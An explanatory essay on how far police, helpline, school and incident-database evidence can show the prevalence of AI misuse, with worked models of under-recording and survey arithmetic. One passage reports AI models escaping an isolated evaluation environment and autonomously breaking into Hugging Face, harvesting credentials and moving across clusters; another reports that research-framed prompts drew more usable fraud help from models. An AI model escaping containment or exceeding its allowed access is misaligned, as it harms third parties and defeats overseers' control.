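# What frontline practitioner reports can reveal about the real prevalence of AI misuse

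## AI misuse, frontline practitioners and what prevalence means

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm or break the law. Examples include an investment fraud that relies on a faked video of a celebrity and a sexual image that a pupil makes of a classmate with a "nudify" app. Police officers, fraud investigators, teachers, helpline staff and computer security teams are usually the first to encounter such cases. People trying to measure the prevalence of AI misuse therefore often turn to surveys and interviews of these workers, and to their case files. Whether these sources can show how common misuse is depends first on what counts as a case.

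The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from the spread of AI through society. Its glossary defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Misuse therefore requires a person who uses an AI system for a harmful or unlawful purpose. The definition sets no minimum for how much the AI must contribute.

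### Two boundary cases

Suppose a scammer writes a fraudulent email unaided and then asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. Under the definition, this is AI misuse because the scammer deliberately uses the chatbot for fraud. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) similarly lists translation tools that limit grammar and spelling mistakes among the criminal uses of AI, alongside cloned voices and forged identity documents.

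It seems better to count a case in which AI only corrected the spelling, and to record separately what the AI contributed. Clumsy spelling has long warned people off fraudulent messages, so removing it may well help the fraud. A minimum threshold would also be hard to apply, because the person who receives a well-spelled email cannot know how the sender wrote it. A reasonable objection is that many ordinary writing tools now contain AI, so the count may end up measuring how many offenders use ordinary software. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of Australian adolescents, listed the writing assistant Grammarly alongside ChatGPT and Claude when explaining to respondents what AI meant. A definition this wide also includes a large number of real cases that almost nobody can recognise.

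The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, raises a different difficulty. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an intruder got into part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset, harvested credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company called the intruder an "attacker" and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. An incident responder classifying the case that week would very likely have filed it as AI misuse.

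Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers. One was a pre-release system running without the standard safety filters. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

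On these facts, the break-in was what Bengio and colleagues call a malfunction, not AI misuse. OpenAI's staff chose to run the evaluation, perhaps carelessly, but nobody used the models with the aim of harming Hugging Face. The damage and the logs were the same either way. The classification depended on the intent of the people behind the agents, which the victim had no means of finding out. Any definition based on intent has this weakness in practice. A tally of AI misuse made on 17 July would have contained a false attribution, meaning a case recorded as AI misuse in which no offender used AI or no misuse took place.

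### Who meets the cases, and what they produce

A frontline practitioner is someone whose job brings them into direct contact with cases. Examples include detectives, bank fraud investigators, teachers, helpline workers and the analysts who classify abuse images for child-protection bodies. Incident responders also qualify because they investigate and contain computer intrusions, as Hugging Face's security team did in July. An official who reads summaries of the files does not qualify, however well informed.

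Practitioners' knowledge reaches the public in several forms. A case report describes a single event in detail, as Hugging Face's disclosure did. In an interview, a researcher asks a practitioner at length about what they have seen. Bengio and colleagues cite a small study in which 17 educators in the United States expressed growing concern about AI-generated intimate images in schools. A survey asks many people the same questions, and they may be practitioners or members of the public. A caseload count tallies cases in an organisation's own files, such as fraud reports in which victims mention AI.

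Companies produce two other kinds of evidence, transparency data and threat reports, which often appear alongside practitioners' evidence. Transparency data are a platform's counts of the abuse it has found on its services, which it publishes or files with an official body. A threat report describes malicious users that an AI or security company has investigated. In November 2025, for example, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a break-in, a case that Bengio and colleagues also cite. Company investigators typically start from an offender's user account, whereas police officers and helpline workers typically start from a victim.

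### Four quantities behind one number

A headline figure for AI misuse may refer to any of four quantities. Two of these are incidence, the number of new cases in a defined period, and prevalence, the share of a defined population affected in a defined period. Someone who is defrauded three times in a year adds three cases to incidence but counts only once toward prevalence.

A prevalence figure depends a good deal on the period it covers. Roy Morgan (2026), a polling firm, interviewed 10,593 Australian computer users for the Australian Institute of Criminology and reported that 63.9% had experienced some kind of cybercrime in their lifetime and 45.1% in the last 12 months.

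Caseload share is the fraction of a practitioner's or agency's cases in which an offender used AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 referred to AI, according to the trade news site PPC Land. That is a caseload share of 2.2%. Because the denominator is complaints, and many victims never complain, the figure does not measure the share of Americans affected or the share of online crimes that involved AI.

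Severity is the amount of harm, either per case or in total. Complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of more than $893 million out of $20.877 billion, or 4.3%. From the same data, it is accurate to say either that AI features in about 2% of complaints or that it features in about 4% of losses. The average loss was roughly $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 for all complaints.

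The severity of cases and their number can also grow at different rates. City of London Police, the UK's lead force on fraud, analysed reports and found that victims identified AI as a factor 193 times in the financial year 2024–25 and 956 times in 2025–26. The number of these reports grew about fivefold, while the reported losses grew eightfold, from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The average loss per report therefore rose from about £6,200 to £10,000.

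Figures on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people, are easy to confuse in the same way. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, a finding that 15% of UK adults have seen deepfake pornographic images, and a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Only the 2.2% is a prevalence of victimisation. The 15% is a prevalence of exposure, and the 96% is a share of videos, not of people.

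The Australian survey shows how people can change what a figure measures as they repeat it. *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on the website of the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, puts the sample at 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 and reports that AI was involved in 26% of cases of non-consensual sharing of sexual images. This is a share of cases, so estimating prevalence also requires knowing how many young people had such an experience at all. Cubitt and colleagues cite an earlier national study, with data from 2021, which put that at 7.6% before the age of 18. If that rate still held in 2026, AI would have played a part in the experience of about 2% of young people.

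Chaney's summary also contains a figure that looks more like a prevalence: at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. The education news site EducationHQ kept the mention of a close friend. *Sword and shield* (Kelly, 2026), an article for ICMEC Australia, the child-protection organisation that funded the survey, leaves it out and reports that at least one in 25 young Australians experienced the abuse themselves. Under the longer wording, only some of that one in 25 were victims. Since most people have more than one close friend, the share who were victims could be much lower than one in 25.

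### Capability is a separate matter

None of the four quantities measures what AI systems can do for an offender. Researchers measure this capability by testing models, and readers may easily mistake the test results for evidence about crime.

The fullest recent tests of AI misuse in fraud come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and scaling up, and wrote two prompts for each stage. Some versions of the prompts stated the criminal purpose openly, while others presented the same requests as research or security training. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The team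 ran 20,088 evaluations, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 6.

One of the two grades measured "actionability", or how much usable material the answer gave a criminal. 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning the material was ready to use. Among "uncensored" models, which are retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. Answers to innocent-sounding requests scored 0.86 points higher on average than answers to openly criminal ones.

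The 88.5% is a share of answers to prompts that researchers wrote, so it does not show that AI plays a part in few frauds. The researchers also chose the mix of models, scenarios and framings, which does not reflect the mix in real crime. A criminal can ask again or switch to an uncensored model. The tests covered only text, involved little effort to get round safeguards, and used models from 2025 or earlier. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), they also left out agentic tools, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

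Misuse can be common even when it takes little capability, and AI systems can show new capabilities without any new misuse. A great many scammers may rely on AI to correct their spelling, which takes very little capability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack from start to finish. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which described the intrusion as autonomous from end to end. The intrusion greatly changed what AI systems had demonstrably done, but it did not add to the number of cases of AI misuse.

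The AI Security Institute turned to tests partly because it could not answer its question using reports from the field. It explains that fraudsters often conceal what they do, and that reports do not always include details of which models the fraudsters used or how well existing defences performed.

### From real cases to recorded ones

A simple model connects the cases that happen with the cases that someone records:

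R = N × r × d + F

R is the number of recorded cases, and N is the number of real cases in the same population and period. A real case reaches a practitioner with probability r. If it does, someone recognises and records the role of AI with probability d. F is the number of false attributions.

A man who loses money to a caller using a clone of his daughter's voice adds one to N. If he tells nobody, his case drops out at r. If he goes to the police, he may describe the caller simply as a woman who sounded like his daughter, and the officer may file an ordinary impersonation fraud, in which case it drops out at d. Another victim, deceived by a human mimic, may tell the police that it "must have been AI" and so add one to F.

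Suppose that N is 10,000, r is 0.1, d is 0.3 and F is 100. Of the 10,000 real cases, 1,000 reach a practitioner, and in 300 of these somebody records the use of AI. The 100 false attributions bring the total to 400 records. A quarter of the records are wrong, yet 97% of the real cases are missing. Of the 9,700 missing cases, 9,000 never reached a practitioner and 700 are filed under some other description. The fraction of real cases that end up in the count is the capture rate, r × d, which here is 0.03.

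To work back from records to real cases one rearranges the formula as N = (R − F) / (r × d). This requires three numbers that a caseload count does not normally contain. Without them 400 records are compatible with very different worlds, as these invented values illustrate:

| Real cases (N) | Chance of reaching a practitioner (r) | Chance that AI's role is recorded (d) | False attributions (F) | Records (R) | Real cases missed |
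|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 | 400 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 400 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 200 | 400 | 99.8% |

The value of r depends heavily on which practitioner is counting. Of the people who reported intimate image abuse to the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, only 4% also went to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). Cases that reach a practitioner may also differ in kind from those that do not (a selection effect). The value of d varies with the type of misuse and must be close to zero for the scammer with the spelling checker. F depends mostly on how many cases without AI an agency handles and how readily its staff or the victims suspect AI in them, and it has little to do with N.

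Trends can be as misleading as totals. If d doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example, because victims have read about deepfakes or a form has a new tick-box, the records rise from 400 to 700 while the number of real cases stays the same. The fivefold rise in the City of London Police figures probably reflects some real growth, since otherwise recognition would have had to improve about fivefold in a single year. We cannot tell from the two totals how much of the rise is growth and how much is better recognition.

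Good values for these quantities are scarce. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-generated content in crime remain limited, and their conclusion says the same of most of the risks they cover. They give several reasons. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, which collect individual cases, rather than from population-level studies. People and institutions hesitate to report fraud or abuse because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, which lowers r. Fakes have become hard to recognize, which lowers d; in one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Content is also hard to trace to whoever made it, especially if they used a freely downloadable model. Bengio and colleagues add that a rise in observed cyberattacks may reflect help from AI or better detection. They find little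 agreement among experts on the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion, AI-enabled sabotage, or child sexual abuse material in schools.

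## Case reports and incident databases

Individual cases are the most plentiful public evidence of AI misuse, and one good case can prove a fair amount. In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with convincing deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

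| Claim | Does the Arup case support it? |
|---|---|
| Fraudsters have used deepfakes in a group video call to steal money | Yes; one verified case is enough |
| A single fraud of this kind can cost more than $25 million | Yes |
| A video call is a reliable way to check a suspicious message | No; the case is a counterexample |
| The fraud would have failed without AI | Partly; the worker had doubts until the call, but fraudsters also impersonate executives successfully by email |
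| Such frauds usually cost millions | No; the size of the loss helped to make the case news |
| Such calls usually succeed | No; firms that see through a fake call rarely publicise it |
| Such frauds are common, or becoming more common | No |

Cases like this are easy to overinterpret. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives a $25.6 million scam, evidently the one against Arup, as an example of harm from general-purpose AI. But the police and Arup did not name the software, and the fraudsters may well have used a specialised tool for faking faces and voices.

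A hundred verified cases would still not yield a rate of misuse. Each one raises the minimum number of real cases by one but leaves the maximum unchanged, because the share of real cases that get recorded is unknown. A larger collection is not more representative, as a larger random sample would tend to be, because journalists prefer expensive or strange cases and that bias doesn't shrink as stories accumulate.

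### How the databases are built

The AI Incident Database has collected cases since November 2020. It covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Volunteers send in news stories, mostly ones they happen to have read, and editors decide whether a story describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each.

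*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. The database's editors do not try to settle whether an offender really used AI, so most incident titles contain a word such as "purported" or "reportedly".

A case therefore has to pass through more steps to reach an incident database than to reach a police record. In the worked example above, practitioners correctly recorded 300 of 10,000 real cases. If journalists cover one in 20 of those 300, and volunteers submit half of the resulting stories, the database gains seven or eight entries.

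The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automatically compiles a much larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the monitor with the AI Incident Database, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the database held 1,460 incidents.

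The monitor's automatic searches find more events, but they also count some more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so if newspapers return to a case a month later, the software may record a second incident. It also logs articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These were mostly chatbot failures rather than misuse, but the same software counts both.

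The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its entries from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own, and uses a language model to sort them by type and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the trends as indicative. According to an undated summary in the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all entries and 57% of those for 2025.

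Such percentages reflect news coverage as much as actual harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents involving generative AI, and warned that their data probably do not represent the real frequency of harms. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, thinks the AI Incident Database may over-represent misuse because misuse has dominated recent public debate. Among cases of misuse, the press is more likely to report a deepfake of Elon Musk than a scam email with good spelling.

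### Two totals for the same year

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025 in the same database, according to TechRound.

The most likely explanation for the gap of 16 is that Cybernews counted earlier. Editors keep adding old events, and Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years change as a result. Voice&Data had published the figure of 346 by 21 January 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists, in order, the 108 entries that the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026. After the first event of January 2026, the list contains 17 more entries dated 2025, which would cover the gap. This remains an inference without the exact dates of the two counts.

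The same list contains seven events from 2024, four from 2023 and one from 2020. The count of 233 incidents for 2024 appeared in the 2025 edition of the AI Index, so it probably omits later additions. If anything, this makes the comparison with 362 fairer, since both are early counts.

A bigger difficulty is that entries represent very different amounts and kinds of harm. One entry in Atherton's list covers 5,000 Swedish investors who reportedly lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. Another covers sexual images of at least 400 pupils at a school in Mexico, and a third covers the owner of a play school in India who lost about $1,080 to a voice-cloning scam. Each counts as one entry, as does a report that a self-driving taxi killed a cat. The FBI recorded more than 22,000 AI-related complaints for 2025, about 62 times the database's number of entries for the whole world.

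### Does a rising count mean rising misuse?

The total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. To conclude that misuse rose too, one has to assume that:

1. the growth is in entries about misuse;
2. journalists cover a constant share of real cases;
3. volunteers submit a constant share of the coverage;
4. editors keep to the same rules about what counts as an incident, and as one incident.

The growth seems to be in misuse. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) used the MIT tracker's classification and found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other category.

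Press interest, however, has clearly grown. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so AI news has grown even faster than incidents. A constant rate of coverage is therefore hard to believe, though misuse may also have grown.

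Coverage also comes in bursts. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was in the news for producing sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was making 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Atherton's list of AI Incident Database entries has a single entry for the episode.

Submission effort is harder to judge. There are so few regular contributors that a handful of people setting up keyword alerts or starting to search in other languages could noticeably raise the count. The editors added 101 entries between August and October 2025, based on the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 148 between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Some of that increase may come from extra work by volunteers and editors.

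The AI Incident Database has changed its criteria over time and describes them as a "growing rule set". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that by 2022 the database's editors had built up a backlog of reports that did not meet the definition of an incident, and that they created new categories to deal with it. The second version of the editorial guide dates from October 2026.

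The editors would have a lot of discretion even under fixed rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes harms with no clear start or end, near-identical harms that recur, and news stories that merge several events into one. The 5,000 Swedish investors share one entry, while scams that impersonate Elon Musk received at least four separate entries in the winter of 2025–26.

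Misuse probably has increased, because the tools have become cheaper and better. The incident counts add little evidence for this, and they cannot show whether the increase was 10% or 1,000%. Surveys, unlike incident counts, have a known denominator. In one by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covered AI incidents of every kind, so it does not directly measure the trend in misuse.

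### When two sources are one

Entry 1054 in the AI Incident Database summarizes a threat report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in April 2025. According to the database's *Malicious actors*, the report described several separate misuses of Claude, including a network of more than 100 social media bots and a recruitment fraud aimed at Eastern Europeans. The database files them all as one incident. It adds that Anthropic banned the accounts but could not confirm what the users went on to do.

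The OECD monitor does something similar in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises*, an entry based on the security company CrowdStrike's 2025 threat report. The report is a general survey of attackers' methods, but the entry's AI-generated explanation labels it an "AI Incident".

Anyone who cites a threat report and an incident database as agreeing sources may be citing one source twice, because the database entry may be based on the report. Suppose two sources are each wrong about one case in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same case one time in 100. If the second source copies the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence.

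The intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 appears in the company's own report, in the AI Incident Database as entry 1263, in Booth's article and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Anthropic is the original source for all four accounts. The database dates the incident to 13 November, the day Anthropic published its report, although the company had detected the intrusion in mid-September.

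News coverage of a trend can also inflate the counts used as evidence for it. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an entry in the monitor based on an article about the growth of deepfakes. The article thus added to a count that other journalists may cite as evidence of that growth. Avoiding this requires tracing every entry back to whoever first observed the event and counting those observers.

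### The comparison with drug safety

Medicines regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can send the regulator a spontaneous report, meaning one that wasn't requested for a study. Analysts then compare how often a health problem appears in reports about different drugs. If 20 of 200 reports about a new drug (10%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs, they have good reason to suspect the new drug.

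The 20 reports do not show how often the drug causes liver failure. Twenty cases would be one in 500 patients if 10,000 people took the drug, but one in 50,000 if a million did. The true number of cases could be much higher, because doctors report only a small fraction of side effects, or lower, because some of the 20 patients may have fallen ill for other reasons. Reports also tend to rise after newspapers cover a side effect, even if the drug is harming no more people than before. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore warns against using its reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Regulators use such reports to decide what to investigate, and then estimate the frequency from studies that follow a known number of patients.

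Incident databases serve the same purpose. The Arup case alone gave companies reason to change how they approve large payments, however common such frauds are. But working out how often the harm occurs is harder for AI misuse than for drugs. Sales and prescriptions show roughly how many people took a drug, and most patients have no reason to hide it. Offenders hide their use of AI, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that failed attacks go unreported. They tried to estimate trends in several kinds of misuse while allowing for exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. They didn't have enough data to classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters targeted.

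## Interviews with practitioners and surveys of them

Practitioners know of many cases that have not appeared in news reports or incident databases. Researchers can learn about these cases by interviewing a few practitioners at length or by surveying many. Interviews are good for learning how cases happen and what people do about them. Estimating how common the cases are is much harder with either method.

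### The Stanford interviews on "nudify" apps

Nudify apps quickly turn photographs of clothed people into realistic fake nudes. Starting in mid-2023, American news outlets reported that boys at several schools had used such apps on pictures of their classmates. Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025 about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, including these school cases.

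*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports interviews with nine employees of non-governmental organisations, eight staff at online platforms, eight groups that provide online training for schools, seven academics, six current or former law enforcement officers, and four state legislators or their aides. Three more interviewees worked for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US tipline for online child abuse, and two for the government. The others were two victims, a victim's parent, a victim's lawyer and one teacher. The research team found interviewees mostly through existing contacts, or wrote to people whose contact details were public. It could not get an interview with any school leader.

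The researchers also used public records requests to get documents from four school districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington. They had picked the districts because news reports described incidents at five of their schools. Since every school in this part of the study had a case, the documents cannot show what share of schools do. The researchers could still use them to study how schools respond, and found that some were slow to act on a tip or failed to tell the authorities in time.

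Some interviewees had not heard of pupils making such images being a problem in schools, while others thought it was common. The researchers found no pattern in who held which view, and concluded that prevalence was unclear but appeared to be "not overwhelmingly high". Pfefferkorn's main reason is that if some of these people were hearing little about such incidents, relatively few schools could have handled a known case. The number of incidents in the news was also tiny for a country with more than 54 million schoolchildren, although two surveys had confirmed that incidents were happening.

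The first reason has some force, because a group that trains staff at dozens of schools would probably have heard something if half of those schools had dealt with a nudify case. But it is evidence only about cases that schools know about and discuss with outsiders. Pfefferkorn points out that schools may deal with incidents internally, and some interviewees suspected schools of wanting to hide them. Pupils may also not tell the school. The news count is weaker evidence still, because journalists depend on somebody making a case public.

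"Not overwhelmingly high" could also mean that one school in 100 has had a case, or that one in five has. In September 2025 Pfefferkorn still said that "we don't have an accurate view of how widespread the problem may be", according to Stanford HAI's *How do we protect children in the age of AI* (2025).

### An acceleration without a count

In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Burton (2025) reached a firmer conclusion, in this case about the trend in AI-enabled crime. Burton wrote that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but that there was "widespread evidence emerging of a substantial acceleration". According to the abstract, this was clearest in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

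Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes four months of research that included consultation and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. Werner (2025), in *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report*, says the research also used expert workshops and AI-driven simulations.

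Showing that a crime is growing requires counts made in the same way for at least two dates, and showing that the growth is accelerating requires at least three. Neither Burton's abstract nor the university's announcement contains such counts. The report recommended a new task force to collate data from across UK law enforcement and log how criminal groups use AI, which suggests that the police did not already have the figures.

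Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, report that participants in a workshop the institute co-hosted on 12 March 2025 had noticed fraud, child exploitation and online scams becoming more automated and larger in scale. The examples included the Hong Kong video-call fraud against Arup and a study that had collected 3,512 AI-generated abuse images from a dark-web forum. Lawal and Jones write that these developments are "not one-off anomalies". They may well be right, but a single fraud and a single count from one forum can't show a trend on their own.

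When investigators say they are seeing more AI, they are comparing this year's work with their own past work. That comparison has some value but can mislead. An officer who becomes known as the AI specialist will start receiving AI cases from colleagues and will get better at spotting them. Researchers are also more likely to invite that officer to a workshop than a colleague who has never encountered a deepfake. If everyone at the workshop has heard about the Arup deepfake fraud, their agreement partly reflects one widely told story.

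AI-enabled crime was probably growing in early 2025, but the interviews don't show how quickly. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* reports that a later study published by the same Turing centre, based on more than 100 million posts on criminal forums, found that cybercriminals were still struggling to use AI effectively.

### What "I have not seen it" is worth

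Some of the Stanford interviewees had not heard of nudify incidents in schools. Researchers can turn an answer like this into a number if the practitioner knows how many cases they have handled.

If an investigator has handled 300 cases and none involved AI, we can say with 95% confidence that AI is involved in less than about 1% of such cases. When a fraction p of cases involve AI, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

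The rule gives much weaker results for people who see few cases. A teacher who has dealt with ten incidents involving sexual images, none of them made with AI, can only rule out a share above 26%. (The exact formula is needed here, since 3/n is a poor approximation for such a small number.)

The rule also assumes that investigators recognise every AI case. If they notice AI in only a fraction d of the cases that involve it, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). For 300 cases, the limit rises from 1% to 3.3% if d is 0.3, and to 10% if d is 0.1. If d is zero, as it must be for scam emails whose spelling a chatbot has corrected, the rule sets no limit, however many cases investigators review without noticing AI.

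This can happen even among specialists, such as analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. They label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if the person who made it left information about how they used AI, according to Euronews (2026). They would not label an AI-generated image that met none of these criteria. As image generators improve, d falls, and an analyst's lack of reports becomes weaker evidence that such images are absent.

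Asking more people does not solve this, because it reduces the role of chance but does not change d. If twenty investigators have handled 300 cases each and none has found AI use in any of the 6,000, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.05%. But if all twenty rely on the same visible mistakes to spot fakes, they will all miss the same ones.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that frontline staff at online platforms believed AI-generated abuse material was still rare on their services. It also notes that mainstream platforms report the abuse material they discover without systematically trying to determine whether it is AI-generated, leaving that task to the national tipline and the police. The staff may be right, but their enormous caseloads lend the belief little support if nobody was checking which material was AI-generated.

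### "Have you ever encountered it?"

Surveys often ask practitioners whether they have ever come across AI misuse. The percentage who say yes depends as much on how many cases they have handled as on how common misuse is.

If 0.5% of cases involve AI and each respondent has handled 200 cases, about 63% of respondents (1 − 0.995^200) will have met at least one case involving AI. A newspaper could then accurately report that most investigators have encountered AI misuse, even though only 1 case in 200 involves it. The table gives the percentage who would answer yes for other values, assuming that everyone recognises AI when they meet it.

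| Share of cases involving AI | 20 cases each | 200 cases each | 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A result of roughly 63% appears three times, even though the share of cases involving misuse differs by a factor of 50. The question is also little use once misuse becomes moderately common. If respondents have 200 cases each and the share rises from 2% to 20%, the percentage answering yes only goes from 98% to 100%. Nor can the answers show a decline, because someone who encountered one deepfake in 2023 will truthfully answer yes for the rest of their career.

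Bracket Foundation's *Generative AI* reports that more than half of 107 law enforcement officers in 28 countries, surveyed in April and May 2024, had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their work. It also states that about 4,700 of the 36 million reports to the US tipline in 2023, or one in 7,700, contained verified AI-generated material. If officers' cases had the same share, an officer would need to handle about 5,300 cases to have an even chance of encountering one with such material. If the share were 1%, the figure that the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives for the images the IWF acted on in 2025, about 70 cases would be enough. The survey result fits either share, depending on how many cases the officers had handled.

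The report says that the survey results "make no claim of global representation". Aoukar, Maddox and Apple (2026) repeat that caution in *Generative AI*, an article about the same research. The survey answers were more than a year and a half old when the article appeared in January 2026, which is a long time for this technology.

Bracket Foundation also states that law enforcement in the United States finds AI-generated material in approximately 50% of seizures, citing an interview with one person. Even if that person's estimate is right, the table's arithmetic applies to seized devices as it does to officers, so a figure that sounds far more alarming than one in 7,700 can result from a small proportion of AI-generated images. If one image in 1,000 is AI-generated and a typical device holds 1,000 images, about 63% of devices will contain at least one.

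### One incident, many witnesses

Polls of teachers are also hard to interpret because many teachers may know about the same incident. In a 2026 Teacher Tapp poll, 23% of secondary teachers and 3% of primary teachers were aware of a pupil creating an AI-generated sexual image or video of another pupil, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. Twelve per cent of secondary teachers said pupils had targeted a member of staff.

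To see what the 23% could mean, imagine 100 secondary schools, each with 70 teachers and 1,000 pupils. In one version, 23 of the schools have had a single incident, and every teacher there heard about it. In another, every school has had four incidents, but only four or five teachers heard about each. About 23% of teachers answer yes in both versions, but there are 23 incidents in the first and 400 in the second. If each incident had one victim, the share of pupils affected would be 0.023% in the first version and 0.4% in the second.

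The poll also gives large schools more weight, since they have more teachers to answer it. They also have more pupils, so they are more likely to have had an incident. The percentage of teachers who know of a case will therefore tend to be higher than the percentage of schools that have had one, at least if teachers in large and small schools are equally likely to hear about an incident at their school.

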